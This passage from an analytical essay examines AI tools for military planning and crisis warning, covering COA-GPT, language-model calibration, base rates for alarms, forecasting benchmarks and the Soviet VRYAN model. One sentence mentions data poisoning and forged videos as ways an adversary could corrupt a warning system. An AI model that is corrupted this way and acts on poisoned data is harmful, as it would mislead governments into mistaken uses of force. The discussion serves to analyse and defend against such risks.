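Vidra and colleagues also found a fault in their own software. The program stored a setting for how a scenario was framed but never used it when writing plans, so a test of whether framing mattered showed a change of exactly zero. After they fixed the fault, framing did affect the results. In a crisis, staff might hear that an assumption "makes no difference" and take this as a sign of a robust recommendation, but a change of exactly zero is a reason to suspect that the software never used the assumption.

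### COA-GPT

The third way is to have a language model write and justify the options. In *COA-GPT*, an early experiment at the US Army Research Laboratory, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) combined this with simulation. They gave GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, a mission, a description of the terrain, a list of units on both sides and extracts from military doctrine. The mission was to cross a river, destroy all hostile forces and seize an objective. The model wrote a plan with one order for every friendly unit, and the researchers ran the plan in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II.

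A plan gained 10 points for each friendly unit that crossed a bridge and for each enemy unit destroyed. It lost 10 for each friendly unit destroyed and for each retreat across a bridge. The researchers tested five plans for each version of the system and simulated each plan ten times.

COA-GPT's main appeal was its speed. It wrote a plan in seconds and could take in new forces or terrain without retraining, whereas the reinforcement-learning program used for comparison had needed 112,000 simulated battles to learn the scenario. COA-GPT's plans improved after two rounds of standard human instructions, such as telling both aviation units to attack the enemy's aircraft. The best version's average score was 3.4% below a human expert's.

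However, COA-GPT's plans lost more friendly units than the other methods did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that this was because COA-GPT gave each unit a single order at the start, while the human and the other programs could keep adjusting. The enemy was also easy to predict because most of its forces held fixed defensive positions. The game is mostly deterministic, so repeating a plan ten times produced much the same battle each time. Most of the variation across the fifty simulations came from differences between the plans, so they were not a broad test of uncertainty.

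The scoring also contains value judgements. Losing a friendly unit subtracts as many points as destroying an enemy unit adds. Leaving the bridges aside, a plan that destroys twelve enemy units and loses ten friendly ones scores 20, the same as a plan that destroys two and loses none, though few commanders would consider the two plans equally good.

Gallitelli compares this scoring with the American body count in Vietnam, which encouraged units to exaggerate enemy deaths and failed to measure the enemy's determination. He notes that COA-GPT's measures leave out civilian opinion and long-term consequences. He still sees value in software that can produce dozens of alternatives when a staff has time for only two or three. That seems right, provided the staff don't also rely on the game's score to choose among them.

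### The 2026 architecture

Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, propose a fuller design. Two of them work for South Korea's defence ministry and its defence research agency. Their system would follow the four phases of army planning, with a different kind of model for each task:

- **Mission analysis.** A language model extracts the task, purpose and constraints from the written orders, and other models add current information about the battlefield.
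- **Option development.** Software generates feasible plans from the terrain, the enemy's positions and the forces available.
- **Option analysis.** A simulation plays each plan against the most likely enemy plan.
- **Selection.** The system compares the plans by probability of success, expected damage and reliability, and recommends one.

Alongside these phases, other models would build a picture of the enemy. The system would map observed units with solid lines and units that a model inferred from enemy doctrine and terrain with dashed lines, which is a good way to keep users from mistaking estimates for facts. It would also estimate how likely the enemy is to choose each possible plan.

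The third phase doesn't make full use of those probabilities. A simulation that tests options only against the most likely enemy plan ignores everything else the enemy might do. In the running example, an attack is the most likely outcome, at 70%. If the enemy attacks, the losses are 60, 35 and 30, and striking first has the lowest. A ranking based on that outcome alone would recommend striking first at any probability of attack above 50%. Expected loss ranks reinforcing best because it also counts the 30% chance that a strike would start an unnecessary war.

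Park and colleagues want commanders to see how the system reached each result, and they leave the final decision to humans. But they don't explain how to weigh a better chance of success against heavier damage, which the losses are supposed to determine. They also describe an architecture rather than a working system, and leave its validation to future work.

Neither COA-GPT nor this architecture addresses whether to use force. COA-GPT received an order to attack, so no plan could win by avoiding the battle. Park and colleagues exclude strategy because it involves diplomacy and politics. A government that adapted such a system to a crisis would have to add diplomatic and political considerations itself, and these include most of the losses in the table.

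### Where a language model's "70%" comes from

A staff officer could instead ask a chatbot, which might answer that there is a 70% chance of attack and that reinforcing is the best option. A language model generates text piece by piece, so it can give this answer without doing the calculation above. If it does write out the calculation, an adviser can check the arithmetic, but the model may have invented the losses it used.

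According to *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), training teaches such a model how people express certainty, but not whether that certainty is usually justified. The paper argues for a rival kind of model built on numerical data, so it is not a neutral source. But *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a broad survey, similarly reports that models' stated confidence imitates the language of their training data.

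Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, examined the internal activity of three small open models as they answered quiz questions. This activity contained a fairly good signal of how likely an answer was to be correct, but the models' stated confidence followed a separate signal almost unrelated to it. When a model had to solve a problem and rate its confidence in the same response, the two signals pointed in opposite directions. An officer who asks for a recommendation and a confidence level in one message makes a similar request.

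A model's stated confidence can be much higher than its accuracy. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than accuracy and 25 to 60 points higher than the probabilities the models had assigned to their own answers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found smaller errors in four models, including GPT-4o, but stated confidence was still less accurate than an internal measure that the researchers had adjusted to match the models' results. The internal measure also predicted when a model would decline to answer, so the models do seem to use some estimate of their own reliability, though their stated confidence doesn't reflect it very well.

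These experiments concern a model's confidence in its own answers, which isn't quite the same as the probability it gives to an event. Yamin and colleagues tested event probabilities by asking six small models, with up to 12 billion parameters, how likely events were, such as a student dropping out. In a new conversation, they gave the models the same evidence and also told them how serious each kind of mistake would be. The probabilities should have stayed the same, because how serious a mistake would be is not evidence about what the student will do. But the models changed their probabilities, and often chose actions that didn't follow from the ones they had just stated.

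That could change the recommendation in a crisis. With the higher loss for reinforcing, the threshold for striking is 69%. A model that gave 66% before seeing the losses and 72% afterwards would cross that threshold without any news about the rival.

Yamin and colleagues also replaced one or both losses with irrelevant text. No threshold exists in that case, so the right response is to give the probability, name what is missing and make no recommendation. Models could learn to do this with extra training. This matters because an officer in a hurry may well ask "should we strike?" without listing any losses. A chatbot that answers anyway has in effect supplied its own losses, which nobody in the government has seen or agreed to.

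The most capable models do considerably better. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested a range of models on 500 cases from each of three fields: kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and social-science experiments. They asked 16 differently worded questions about each case, some requesting a probability and others a decision or a bet. For the strongest models, a single number per case, which the researchers interpret as a degree of belief, predicted most of the answers. These models also came close to acting on a threshold, while the wording swayed weaker models more easily.

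This is a serious objection to the view that a stated probability is only imitation. If a model's "70%" also predicts which bets it would take, the figure reflects something stable in how the model responds. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) adds that it can be useful to attribute beliefs to an agent even if it doesn't maximise expected utility exactly. But a model could be consistent and still be wrong about a rival. None of the three fields resembles an international crisis, and a government that must run software on its own secure computers may be using a smaller model than the best available.

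A cautious staff could ask for the probability in a separate conversation, before mentioning any options or losses, and do the calculation in a spreadsheet. This would keep the losses from influencing the probability and show everyone which losses produced the ranking, though the probability could still be wrong.

### How errors pass along the chain

A ranking may depend on a chain of models, and Assaad and Williams identify three kinds of complexity that make errors in such a chain hard to catch. The first, interactive and nonlinear complexity, comes from the connections between the parts. Because of these connections, an error's final effect can be out of proportion to its cause.

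In the running example, suppose the correct probability of attack is 60% and the correct loss from reinforcing before an attack is 35. Reinforcing then ranks above striking, because its expected loss is 23, compared with 38 for striking. Now suppose an image-recognition model counts too many missile launchers. Using that count, the model that estimates the threat raises *p* to 75%, and the simulation raises the loss from reinforcing before an attack to 50. For simplicity, the other losses stay the same.

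Reinforcing would still rank first if only *p* were wrong (27.5 against 35) or if only the loss were wrong (32 against 38). With both errors, the strike ranks first (35 against 38.75). A team that tested the two models separately would therefore have concluded that neither error changed the ranking.

The second kind is software complexity, which covers the unpredictability and opacity of models that learn from data. Assaad and Williams point out that the unpredictability has limits, because a system can't go beyond its function and capabilities. For example, a program that ranks three options will always return some order of those three. But staff wanted the software because it might respond correctly to an unusual crisis, and when it returns an unusual order, they may not be able to tell whether it has done so or made a mistake.

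Dynamic complexity, the third kind, comes from the speed and scale at which AI systems and their data change. Data also reaches a system with different delays, so a recommendation can combine data from different times without showing it. For example, a satellite might photograph a brigade near the border on Monday, and an intercepted message might place it further south on Wednesday. If the system doesn't match both reports to the same brigade, it will count two brigades.

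Older data causes a related problem. Assaad and Williams imagine a model of an adversary's movements trained on peacetime civilian data. The model may work well until the adversary starts preparing for war. After that, the strategy models would use the movement model's errors as if they were facts about the present.

Assaad and Williams recommend that trained experts review the system's safety before anyone uses it, and that a list of events should trigger a new review. That list should probably include replacing any model in the chain, even with a more accurate one. If the old threat model usually overestimated *p* by ten points, staff may have learned to wait for 80% before taking a warning seriously. If they kept that habit with the better model, they would react too late.

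## Checking the probability that an attack is coming

Every expected loss in a ranking depends on *p*, the probability of attack. Suppose a government gets *p* from a warning system that catches 90% of real attacks but also gives a false alarm in 5% of harmless cases. When the alarm sounds, the correct probability of attack could be as low as 2%, though an adviser might conclude that it is about 90%.

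### What an alarm means

The correct probability of an attack after an alarm depends on the base rate of attacks. Bayes' rule combines this rate with the share of attacks the system catches and its false alarm rate. The result is the number of true alarms divided by the total number of alarms.

If one case in 100 ends in an attack, 10,000 cases include 100 attacks, and the system detects 90 of them. It also raises false alarms in 5% of the 9,900 harmless cases, or 495 times. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, are correct.

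| Base rate | True alarms in 10,000 cases | False alarms | Chance of attack after an alarm | Option with the lowest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | About 500 | 2% | Wait |
| 1 in 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% | Wait, narrowly |
| 1 in 10 | 900 | 450 | 67% | Reinforce |

The last column uses the losses from the earlier example, where reinforcing is better than waiting when the probability of an attack is above about 17%, and striking first is better than reinforcing when it is above 90%. At a base rate of 1 in 100, the choice is close, with an expected loss of 9.2 for waiting and 9.6 for reinforcing. Striking first isn't the best option in any row.

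The same rule is easier to use with odds, the ratio of attacks to non-attacks. An alarm from this system multiplies the odds by 90/5, or 18. It raises the probability of an attack to 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, only if the odds were already 1 to 2. So anyone who justifies a first strike with this alarm has to believe that at least one in three comparable cases ends in an attack. If a higher loss from reinforcing lowers the threshold for striking to 69%, a base rate of one in nine is enough.

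An alarm from a second system with the same error rates would multiply the odds of attack by 18 again, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first system's. Two independent alarms would raise the chance of attack from a base rate of 1 in 1,000 to about 24%. If both systems used the same satellite images and misread them in the same way, the second alarm would add almost no information and the chance would stay near 2%.

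### Why the base rate is open to dispute

Suppose a rival has attacked twice in the past 40 years, or about once per 1,000 weeks. In the same period there were 200 border incidents, which makes the rate one attack per 100 incidents. The rival also massed troops near the border 20 times, which makes it one attack per 10 buildups. All three base rates are correct, so an official who wants to wait and one who wants to prepare for war can each choose one that supports their position.

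A base rate from the narrowest group, the 20 times the rival massed troops, is fragile because it rests on only two attacks, even though those 20 cases look most like the present. If the rival had called off one of the attacks at the last minute, the base rate would be 1 in 20, and the chance of attack after an alarm would be 49% instead of 67%.

An adviser can also count the same evidence twice. The system's 5% false alarm rate may come from ordinary weeks, when most borders are quiet. If massed troops help trigger the alarm, it will sound much more often in the 20 cases where the rival massed troops, including the 18 that ended peacefully. An adviser who combines the 1 in 10 base rate with the 5% is therefore counting the troops once to choose the base rate and again to interpret the alarm. The false alarm rate has to come from the same kind of case as the base rate.

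Deeks and colleagues mention that older records are often not in electronic form, which makes it harder to learn from past crises. They also quote a more hopeful report in which the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, argued that massive datasets could contain "predictive clues". Digitising old records and collecting more messages and images would help. But more data about each crisis doesn't increase the number of attacks, which the base rate depends on.

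### Too few attacks to test against

Testing calibration takes many forecasts with known outcomes. Suppose a system gave a 70% chance of attack in ten separate crises. If the system were perfectly calibrated, between five and nine of the crises would end in an attack about 92% of the time. If the true frequency were only 50%, that would still happen 62% of the time. An adviser could therefore learn very little from ten crises about whether "70%" meant 70% or 50%. There have been so few armed attacks since 1945 that a government could wait decades for ten such crises.

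A record without false alarms is weak evidence of a low false alarm rate unless it covers many crises. A vendor might report that its system went through 30 harmless crises without a false alarm. A system with a true false alarm rate of 5% would manage this about 21% of the time, and one with a rate of 10% would manage it about 4% of the time. So the record shows only that the rate is probably below about 10%. This uncertainty matters because, at a base rate of 1 in 10, a false alarm rate of 10% instead of 5% would lower the probability that an alarm is correct from 67% to 50%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 harmless crises without a false alarm.

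The share of attacks that a system catches is even harder to establish. If there have been only two attacks, a system that catches half of all attacks still has a one in four chance of having caught both.

This arithmetic is optimistic because it treats crises as repeated draws from the same pool, when they differ widely and some governments are only bluffing. A rival that learns what the system monitors can also change its behaviour, so the system's past record becomes less relevant as the rival learns more.

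The government's response also makes the system's accuracy harder to judge. If the government reinforces its border after an alarm and no attack follows, nobody can be sure whether the alarm was false or the reinforcements deterred the rival. Reviewers will underrate the system if they count every such case as a false alarm, and overrate it if they accept a vendor's count of every one as a success.

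### Forecasts of armed conflict

Forecasters have far more data on civil wars and other continuing violence. The leading public system is VIEWS, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, which predicts deaths in armed conflict for particular places and periods. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) describes a competition, run by the VIEWS organisers, to predict the number of deaths and state the uncertainty of each prediction.

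Much of the accuracy of such forecasts comes from knowing where people are already fighting. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) tested a simple model that used only where and when past conflict occurred. Over a 36-month forecasting window, it beat nearly every version of VIEWS, including some that used social and geographical data. Only the best combination of VIEWS models did better, and the difference was marginal.

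The simple model had an AUC of 0.93, which means that it would rank a randomly chosen case of conflict above a randomly chosen peaceful case about 93% of the time. Its average precision was only 0.27, which is roughly the share of its warnings that come true, averaged over stricter and looser cut-offs. The two figures can differ this much because conflict is rare, so even a good model produces many false alarms. A vendor who quotes only the AUC leaves out the figure that matters more to someone who has just received a warning.

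These overall figures combine continuing wars with new outbreaks. A model that relies on past fighting has little useful data for places where there has been none, so it is probably less accurate at predicting new outbreaks.

*The geometry of conflict* (2026) gives an example from the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. The VIEWS forecast closely resembled a blurred map of the previous year's deaths. It predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares of the map, but only seven squares had that many. The paper's own model predicted eight such squares. The example shows that a forecast can look sensible while mostly repeating the previous year's pattern, though one border chosen to illustrate a new model isn't enough to tell which model is better overall.

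None of these systems predicts whether one government will decide to attack another. An older paper, *Saving Human Lives* (2014), estimated the probability of a war between states starting within three months. It found that the probability rose when the number of conflict-related news items increased from week to week, and when that number became more variable over the year. Such a link could help a government decide when to look more closely. But war can remain very unlikely even when the link is statistically significant, and newspapers also report heavily on crises that end peacefully.

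### Language models against human forecasters

Language models can forecast almost any event that someone can describe, so they might seem a way around the shortage of data. Researchers usually measure the accuracy of their forecasts with the Brier score. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) defines it as the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while always answering 50% scores 0.25.

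The usual human benchmark is superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models on 300 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.227 (lower is better), only a little better than always saying 50%. Superforecasters typically score 0.15 to 0.20, but the comparison is rough because those figures come from earlier work on similar questions, not the same ones.

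*AIA Forecaster* makes a much stronger claim, that a system which lets language models search for news and combines their forecasts is indistinguishable in accuracy from superforecasters on the ForecastBench benchmark. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by the forecasting platform Metaculus, gives the scores as 0.108 for the system and 0.111 for the superforecasters, but doesn't accept them as proof of parity. The questions had already been resolved when the system answered them, and some of the articles it found revealed later events. The system's developers estimated that 1.65% of the search results did so. They also ran a live test, but it covered only 64 questions and compared the system with a prediction market, not with superforecasters.

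A vendor may show buyers that its warning software "would have predicted" a famous invasion, but a language model trained after the invasion was trained on text about it. Telling the model to answer as if the invasion hadn't happened yet isn't an adequate fix, according to research that the Metaculus review cites. A forecast that the vendor recorded before the event is much better evidence.

The gap between AI and human forecasters has narrowed quickly in live tests. Metaculus regularly compares a team of AI forecasters with a team of its best human forecasters on events that haven't happened yet. A score of zero means the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the humans did better. The AI team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in the spring 2026 tournament, which had 99 questions. The 95% confidence interval for the 2026 score ran from −4.87 to 2.37,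 so the humans' slight lead could easily have been due to chance. Individually, nine of the ten humans still beat every AI forecaster.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post from mid-2026, predicted that AI would match human forecasters in about six months and reported that some top human forecasters were no longer sure of winning. Language models have improved since the spring tournament, so a general claim that humans forecast better may already be out of date.

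But these tournaments contain very little evidence about crises between states. A typical question in the spring tournament was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Its 99 questions covered 17 categories, including geopolitics and nuclear risks, so an equal division would leave about six in each. In the prediction-market test, some categories had between one and four questions, which is too few to show whether a model can recognise a surprise attack, even if one had occurred.

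Forecasting habits that win tournaments may also be wrong for warning of attacks. Metaculus told its own AI forecasters that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. That is sensible advice for most questions, but a forecaster who follows it can score very well for years and still fail to predict an attack.

The Brier score doesn't penalise this much when attacks are rare. Suppose there is one attack in 1,000 weeks. A system that always gives 0% has an average score of 0.001, which looks almost perfect. Another system gives 50% in the week of the attack and in four harmless weeks, and 0% otherwise. Its score is slightly worse, at 0.00125. If the government follows the first system and always waits, its loss is 60. If it reinforces in the five weeks when the second system gives a warning, its loss is 35 for the attack plus 5 for each of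 the four false alarms, or 55. The second system is more useful despite its worse score, so an adviser needs to see hits and false alarms separately.

### When the present differs from the past

A system's error rates describe the cases used to measure them. They may not hold under distribution shift, when the case at hand differs from those the model learned from. For example, a new leader may take more risks than the last one, or an army that used to move by rail may start using roads. The system will still produce a probability, and often nothing in the output will show that the situation is unfamiliar.

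Suppose a rival starts holding large exercises every month and the system's false alarm rate rises from 5% to 20%. At a base rate of 1 in 10, an alarm now means a 33% chance of attack instead of 67%. Staff who rely on last year's test will think an attack is twice as likely as it is. They could also underestimate the danger if a rival adopts weapons that need little visible preparation, because the system would then miss attacks it used to catch.

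Language models' forecasts also become less accurate as their training data ages. The Metaculus review cites a benchmark on which their accuracy on true-or-false forecasting questions fell by 21.5% over four years. Giving the models recent news reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it. In a crisis, the news may be incomplete or false.

Deliberate deception is worse than ordinary error because the opponent chooses when the mistake occurs. A rival could hide its preparations so that the system raises no alarm, or stage threatening activity so often that staff learn to ignore the alarms. A third state that wanted a war between two others could try to make one of them look ready to attack. In the policy briefs compiled by Erskine, Deeks lists data poisoning, in which another state corrupts the information a system learns from, among the ways AI could cause a mistaken resort to force. Deeks,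 Lubell and Murray also foresaw forged videos in which a commander appears to order an attack.

Ordinary testing can't give a reliable error rate for deception. A system might recognise 95% of the forgeries in a test set and still miss the one that a hostile intelligence service has spent a year preparing. Deeks recommends strong data security, and contracts that let the defence department see how suppliers trained their systems. It also helps to check the alarm against a source that the rival can't easily influence, and to ask who would benefit if the government believed the alarm.

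### The Soviet model that scored the danger

The Soviet Union once used a computer model to measure the danger of an American nuclear first strike. The US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described the model in *The Soviet “War Scare”* (1990), drawing on intelligence reports and often qualifying the details with "reportedly". The US government released most of this once top-secret study in 2015.

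The KGB, the Soviet security service, developed the model in the mid-1970s and began running it in 1979. It was called VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". It held 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts considered decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the Politburo, the country's top leadership, reportedly received monthly results.

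The model gave the United States a fixed score of 100. Its experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60, but preferred 70 to leave a margin. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military were to tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. A partly censored passage mentions a pre-emptive Soviet attack within weeks of such a fall, but the missing lines make it unclear who made this claim.

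VRYAN's score measured the relative strength of the United States and the Soviet Union, not the probability of an attack. KGB analysts added the assumption that a United States with decisive superiority might be inclined to strike. But the United States would have been richer and better armed than the Soviet Union whether or not it was planning an attack. By Bayes' rule, evidence that is equally likely in both cases leaves the odds of an attack unchanged, so even a perfect measurement of the balance of power would have provided almost no information about American intentions.

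It isn't clear how much the score influenced the Politburo. The Board found no sign that Soviet military plans depended on it, but suspected that a number that looked scientific appealed to leaders who had nearly all trained as engineers.

The KGB also had people looking for signs of an attack. In 1981 its chairman, Yuri Andropov, announced a worldwide programme that historians usually call RYaN. In a secret speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), a research institute in Washington, he said the KGB's "main objective" was not to miss the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, describes in detail a later catalogue of 292 warning signs from the files of the Stasi, the East German security service. Officers were to watch the White House car park, and earlier instructions had told them to monitor stocks in blood banks.

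Some of the signs RYaN looked for, such as the mass slaughter of cattle, came from the Warsaw Pact's own war plans. Benjamin Fischer, a former CIA officer, thinks the approach suited an earlier age, when states needed time to mobilise. If he is right, RYaN suffered from what is now called distribution shift. Its designers had prepared for another invasion like Germany's in 1941, but a third of American strategic nuclear forces were on permanent alert.

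Fischer found no ranking of the signs by importance, no numerical weights and no total that would have counted as a warning. The 40,000 weights belonged to the computer model, and the East German files mention problems with software and algorithms that apparently remained unsolved. In 1986 the Stasi reported that it could cover 226 of the 292 signs, or 77%. The false alarm rate depends on how often the signs occurred in peacetime, which that figure doesn't measure.

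The reporting was also circular. According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, Moscow required its officers to send alarming information even when they doubted it. The reports then alarmed Moscow, which demanded more. Ten such reports were weaker evidence than ten independent ones, because they largely reflected a single instruction. American agencies may have added to the confusion. The Board quotes an FBI finding that some double agents had passed on material that could be taken to show preparations for a pre-emptive attack.

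In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in releasing nuclear weapons. The exercise would have shown several signs in the later catalogue, including protective gear against chemical weapons and new formats for nuclear orders. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. The American officers in charge of the exercise did nothing in response. The Board considered this the right decision, though the officers had made it by instinct and without guidance.

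Historians disagree about how close this came to war. The Board concluded that the Soviet fear was real, and the CIA (1997) also thought "genuine fears" were closer to the truth than a disinformation campaign. However, Colom Piella (2024), in *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?*, argues that RYaN probably wasn't as central to the 1983 crisis as many accounts claim. The East German files support some caution about RYaN's role, because they show that the Stasi began systematic collection only in 1985. They also show that in 1984 a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence was worried about "the problem of not getting deceived" by the signs.

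US intelligence made the opposite mistake in 1984, when it assured the president that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The Board thought the evidence had never justified such certainty. It wanted analysts to set out a few possible explanations, each with a rough probability and an account of the danger if the government wrongly dismissed it. An adviser could ask for the same from an AI system that reports a single figure. For example, if the system gives a 60% chance that a rival's troop movements mean an attack, the other 40% could be a bluff, an exercise or a frightened response to the government's own forces, and these call for very different replies.

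In Erskine's collection, the political scientists Wheeler and Holmes suggest that AI could help by finding patterns that show a rival is acting out of fear. That would have been valuable in 1983. But the officers who wrote RYaN's reports were under orders to find a threat, so a system trained on those reports would probably have confirmed the threat.

### Breaking the question into testable parts

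Some events that lead up to an attack happen often enough for forecasters to check their predictions. A rival may hold dozens of exercises a year, so forecasters can learn how often its troops stay at the border afterwards. They can also forecast whether the rival will recall reservists or move field hospitals forward.

Suppose the rival would attack only after keeping its troops at the border and then moving its hospitals. A tested model gives a 40% chance of the first step and a 50% chance that the second follows. Nobody can test estimates of the chance that an attack would then follow, and experts' guesses range from 10% to 60%. Multiplying the three figures gives an overall probability of attack between 2% and 12%. This is all below the 17% at which reinforcing becomes better than waiting, so the government doesn't need to resolve the experts' disagreement yet.

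If the hospitals do move, the range becomes 10% to 60% and the untested guess matters a great deal, but the method has at least shown which part of the figure is a guess. The method could also mislead, because the rival might attack without moving any hospitals. Someone has to look for ways this could happen and give them a probability too.

*Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) explores a related technique, which uses a network to link the probabilities of events that affect one another. It also reports that an earlier forecasting tournament, which the US government funded from 2010, had more than 9,000 participants and 600 questions. That is enough questions to test calibration. If a well-calibrated forecaster gave 60 of the events a 70% probability, there would be a more than 95% chance that between 35 and 49 of them happened. If the true frequency were 50%,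 only about 30 would happen.

A defence ministry could run a smaller version in peacetime. The system and the ministry's analysts would each record their probabilities every week, before the outcomes were known, and someone outside both teams would score them. The ministry could also check whether the system calculates base rates explicitly. In the Metaculus review's autumn 2025 survey of the makers of prize-winning AI forecasters, 40% of those in the top 15 said they did this, compared with 7% in the bottom half. The survey can't show that this caused their success, but a warning system is hard to check without its base rate in any case.

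A ministry could use peacetime scores to reject a system that is badly calibrated on ordinary events. A good score is weaker evidence than a bad one, because it shows skill on frequent events while governments are behaving normally, which they stop doing in a crisis. Weekly forecasts also overlap, so 300 quiet weeks provide much less evidence than 300 separate crises would.

### Limiting what a warning may be used for

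Even if nobody can verify the probability of an attack, a government can still limit which decisions depend on it. Zala proposes this, favouring uses such as evasive manoeuvres. He worries that precise conventional missiles, missile defences and anti-satellite weapons already make nuclear deterrence more fragile, and that AI-assisted warning could add to the danger.

The action threshold formula helps explain why limiting the uses is sensible. Suppose that moving a submarine unnecessarily does 1 point of harm and that failing to move it before an attack does 19. The threshold is 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. An alarm that means a 15% chance of attack justifies moving the submarine, and would still do so if the true figure were 10% or 30%, but it is far too weak to justify a first strike.

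Zala also sees a stabilising use for AI, because better detection of unusual patterns could make a state more confident that its nuclear forces would survive an attack and could still retaliate. A government with that confidence has less reason to act on a doubtful warning. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* similarly predicts that the more confident nuclear-armed states are in their ability to retaliate, the less likely they are to adopt AI in dangerous ways.

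The proposal has two problems. First, defensive moves can look like preparations for war, and RYaN's watchers were looking for such moves, including flights by the American president's emergency command planes. An evasive move that a rival can see may raise the probability of attack, so leaders have to weigh that risk as well as the price of the fuel. Second, it is hard to confine information to one purpose. Once a leader has heard "67%", restricting the figure to decisions about moving submarines won't keep it out of the discussion about striking first.

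A government could make the limit more practical by deciding before a crisis what an AI-assisted alarm may trigger. It might let the alarm prompt a search for more evidence, a call to the rival's leaders and some defensive moves that are hard to see from outside. Any proposal to use force would then need evidence that hadn't passed through the system. This could delay the response to a real attack, and a state with vulnerable forces might refuse to accept that. Zala wants risk assessments to also include the early-warning systems of allies without nuclear weapons, since the same leader could take an ally's mistaken alarm for independent confirmation.

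## Checking what each option is predicted to achieve

A government eventually finds out whether a rival attacked, even if its own response makes the result hard to interpret, but it never finds out what the options it rejected would have led to. For example, if it reinforces its border and the crisis ends, it learns something about reinforcing but can't test its estimates for waiting or striking first.

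A system that learns from history has to use other crises to estimate what an option would have achieved where it wasn't chosen. If a government used force, for example, the system estimates the result of restraint from crises where governments held back. This works only if the two groups of crises are alike in everything else that affects the outcome. They usually aren't, because leaders tend to choose force where they expect it to work.

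### A record of 100 crises

Suppose a system learns from this invented record, in which a response succeeds if the rival withdraws its troops within a year.

| Opponent | Success with force | Success with restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 24 of 30 (80%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Strong | 2 of 10 (20%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| All | 26 of 40 (65%) | 29 of 60 (48%) |

Restraint did better against weak opponents and against strong ones, but force looks better overall by 17 percentage points. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, occurs because three-quarters of the crises in which leaders used force involved weak opponents, compared with a third of those in which they held back. The 65% mostly reflects that leaders used force in easier crises.

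A model that learns only the overall pattern will recommend force against a strong opponent, even though force failed in eight out of ten such cases. A fairer method estimates how each policy would have done in all 100 crises, half of which involved weak opponents. Force would have succeeded in 80% of the 50 crises with weak opponents and 20% of the 50 with strong ones, for a total of 50 successes. The same calculation gives 57.5 successes for restraint.

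This correction is possible only because someone recorded the opponent's strength. Leaders may also have acted on information that no dataset contains, such as a private promise from the rival's ally to stay out. If they used force mainly when they had such a promise, force will still look more effective than it is after the correction. Force can also look less effective than it is if governments use it only after everything else has failed, because those are the hardest crises. Adding more crises of the same kind to the data would not remove either error.

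Dividing the record into smaller groups soon leaves too few cases in each. One more success among the ten uses of force against strong opponents would have tied force with restraint at 30%. Staff can also divide the record by the wrong factor. If they compare only crises in which the rival's allies stayed out, they exclude the cases where a strike brought the allies in, which may be the main danger of striking.

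### Opponents choose too

A rival's choices also affect which crises appear in the historical record. Fearon (2002) showed that if states act rationally, a threat made after a rival's challenge will tend to fail in the crises where the threat is most credible. A rival that expects a firm response will challenge only if it is determined enough to face one.

For example, suppose 100 rivals consider challenging a government known to be resolute. Ninety drop the idea and ten go ahead, and a threat makes two of the ten back down. Another 100 consider challenging a government with a reputation for giving way. Sixty go ahead, and an unexpected threat makes 30 of them back down. A dataset of crises would show a 20% success rate for the resolute government's threats and 50% for the other's, even though the resolute government still faces eight rivals and the other faces 30. The 90 rivals that dropped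 the idea don't appear in the dataset, so a system trained on that data would undervalue a reputation for firmness.

The same problem complicates research on nuclear threats. The book chapter *Standoffs* finds that nuclear weapons are "of little use as instruments of coercion" and that leaders often pass up chances to exploit them. Before using that finding in a ranking, staff would need to know how the chapter treats concessions that rivals made before anyone threatened them.

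### A rounding rule in Vietnam

Some of the most convincing evidence on the effects of force comes from the Vietnam War, where something close to chance influenced which hamlets were bombed. An algorithm combined the answers to 169 questions about each hamlet into a security score between 1 and 5, which US planners used as one factor in allocating air strikes. The computer rounded the score to a whole number before printing it, so a hamlet with a score of 2.49 would appear as a 2 and one with 2.51 as a 3, although they were almost equally secure. Hamlets just below such a cut-off were more likely to be bombed than those just above it.

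In *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, Dell and Querubin (2017) compared hamlets on either side of the cut-offs and found that bombing strengthened the insurgency. Going from no bombing to the average amount raised the probability that a village had a guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points and made the local government 25 points less likely to collect taxes. As a check, they looked at a 1969 pilot in which the computer calculated the scores but planners didn't receive them, and found no effect.

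The worse security then counted toward the hamlet's next score, which made more bombing likely. Planners who saw only the scores could have taken the harm from one round of strikes as a reason to bomb again.

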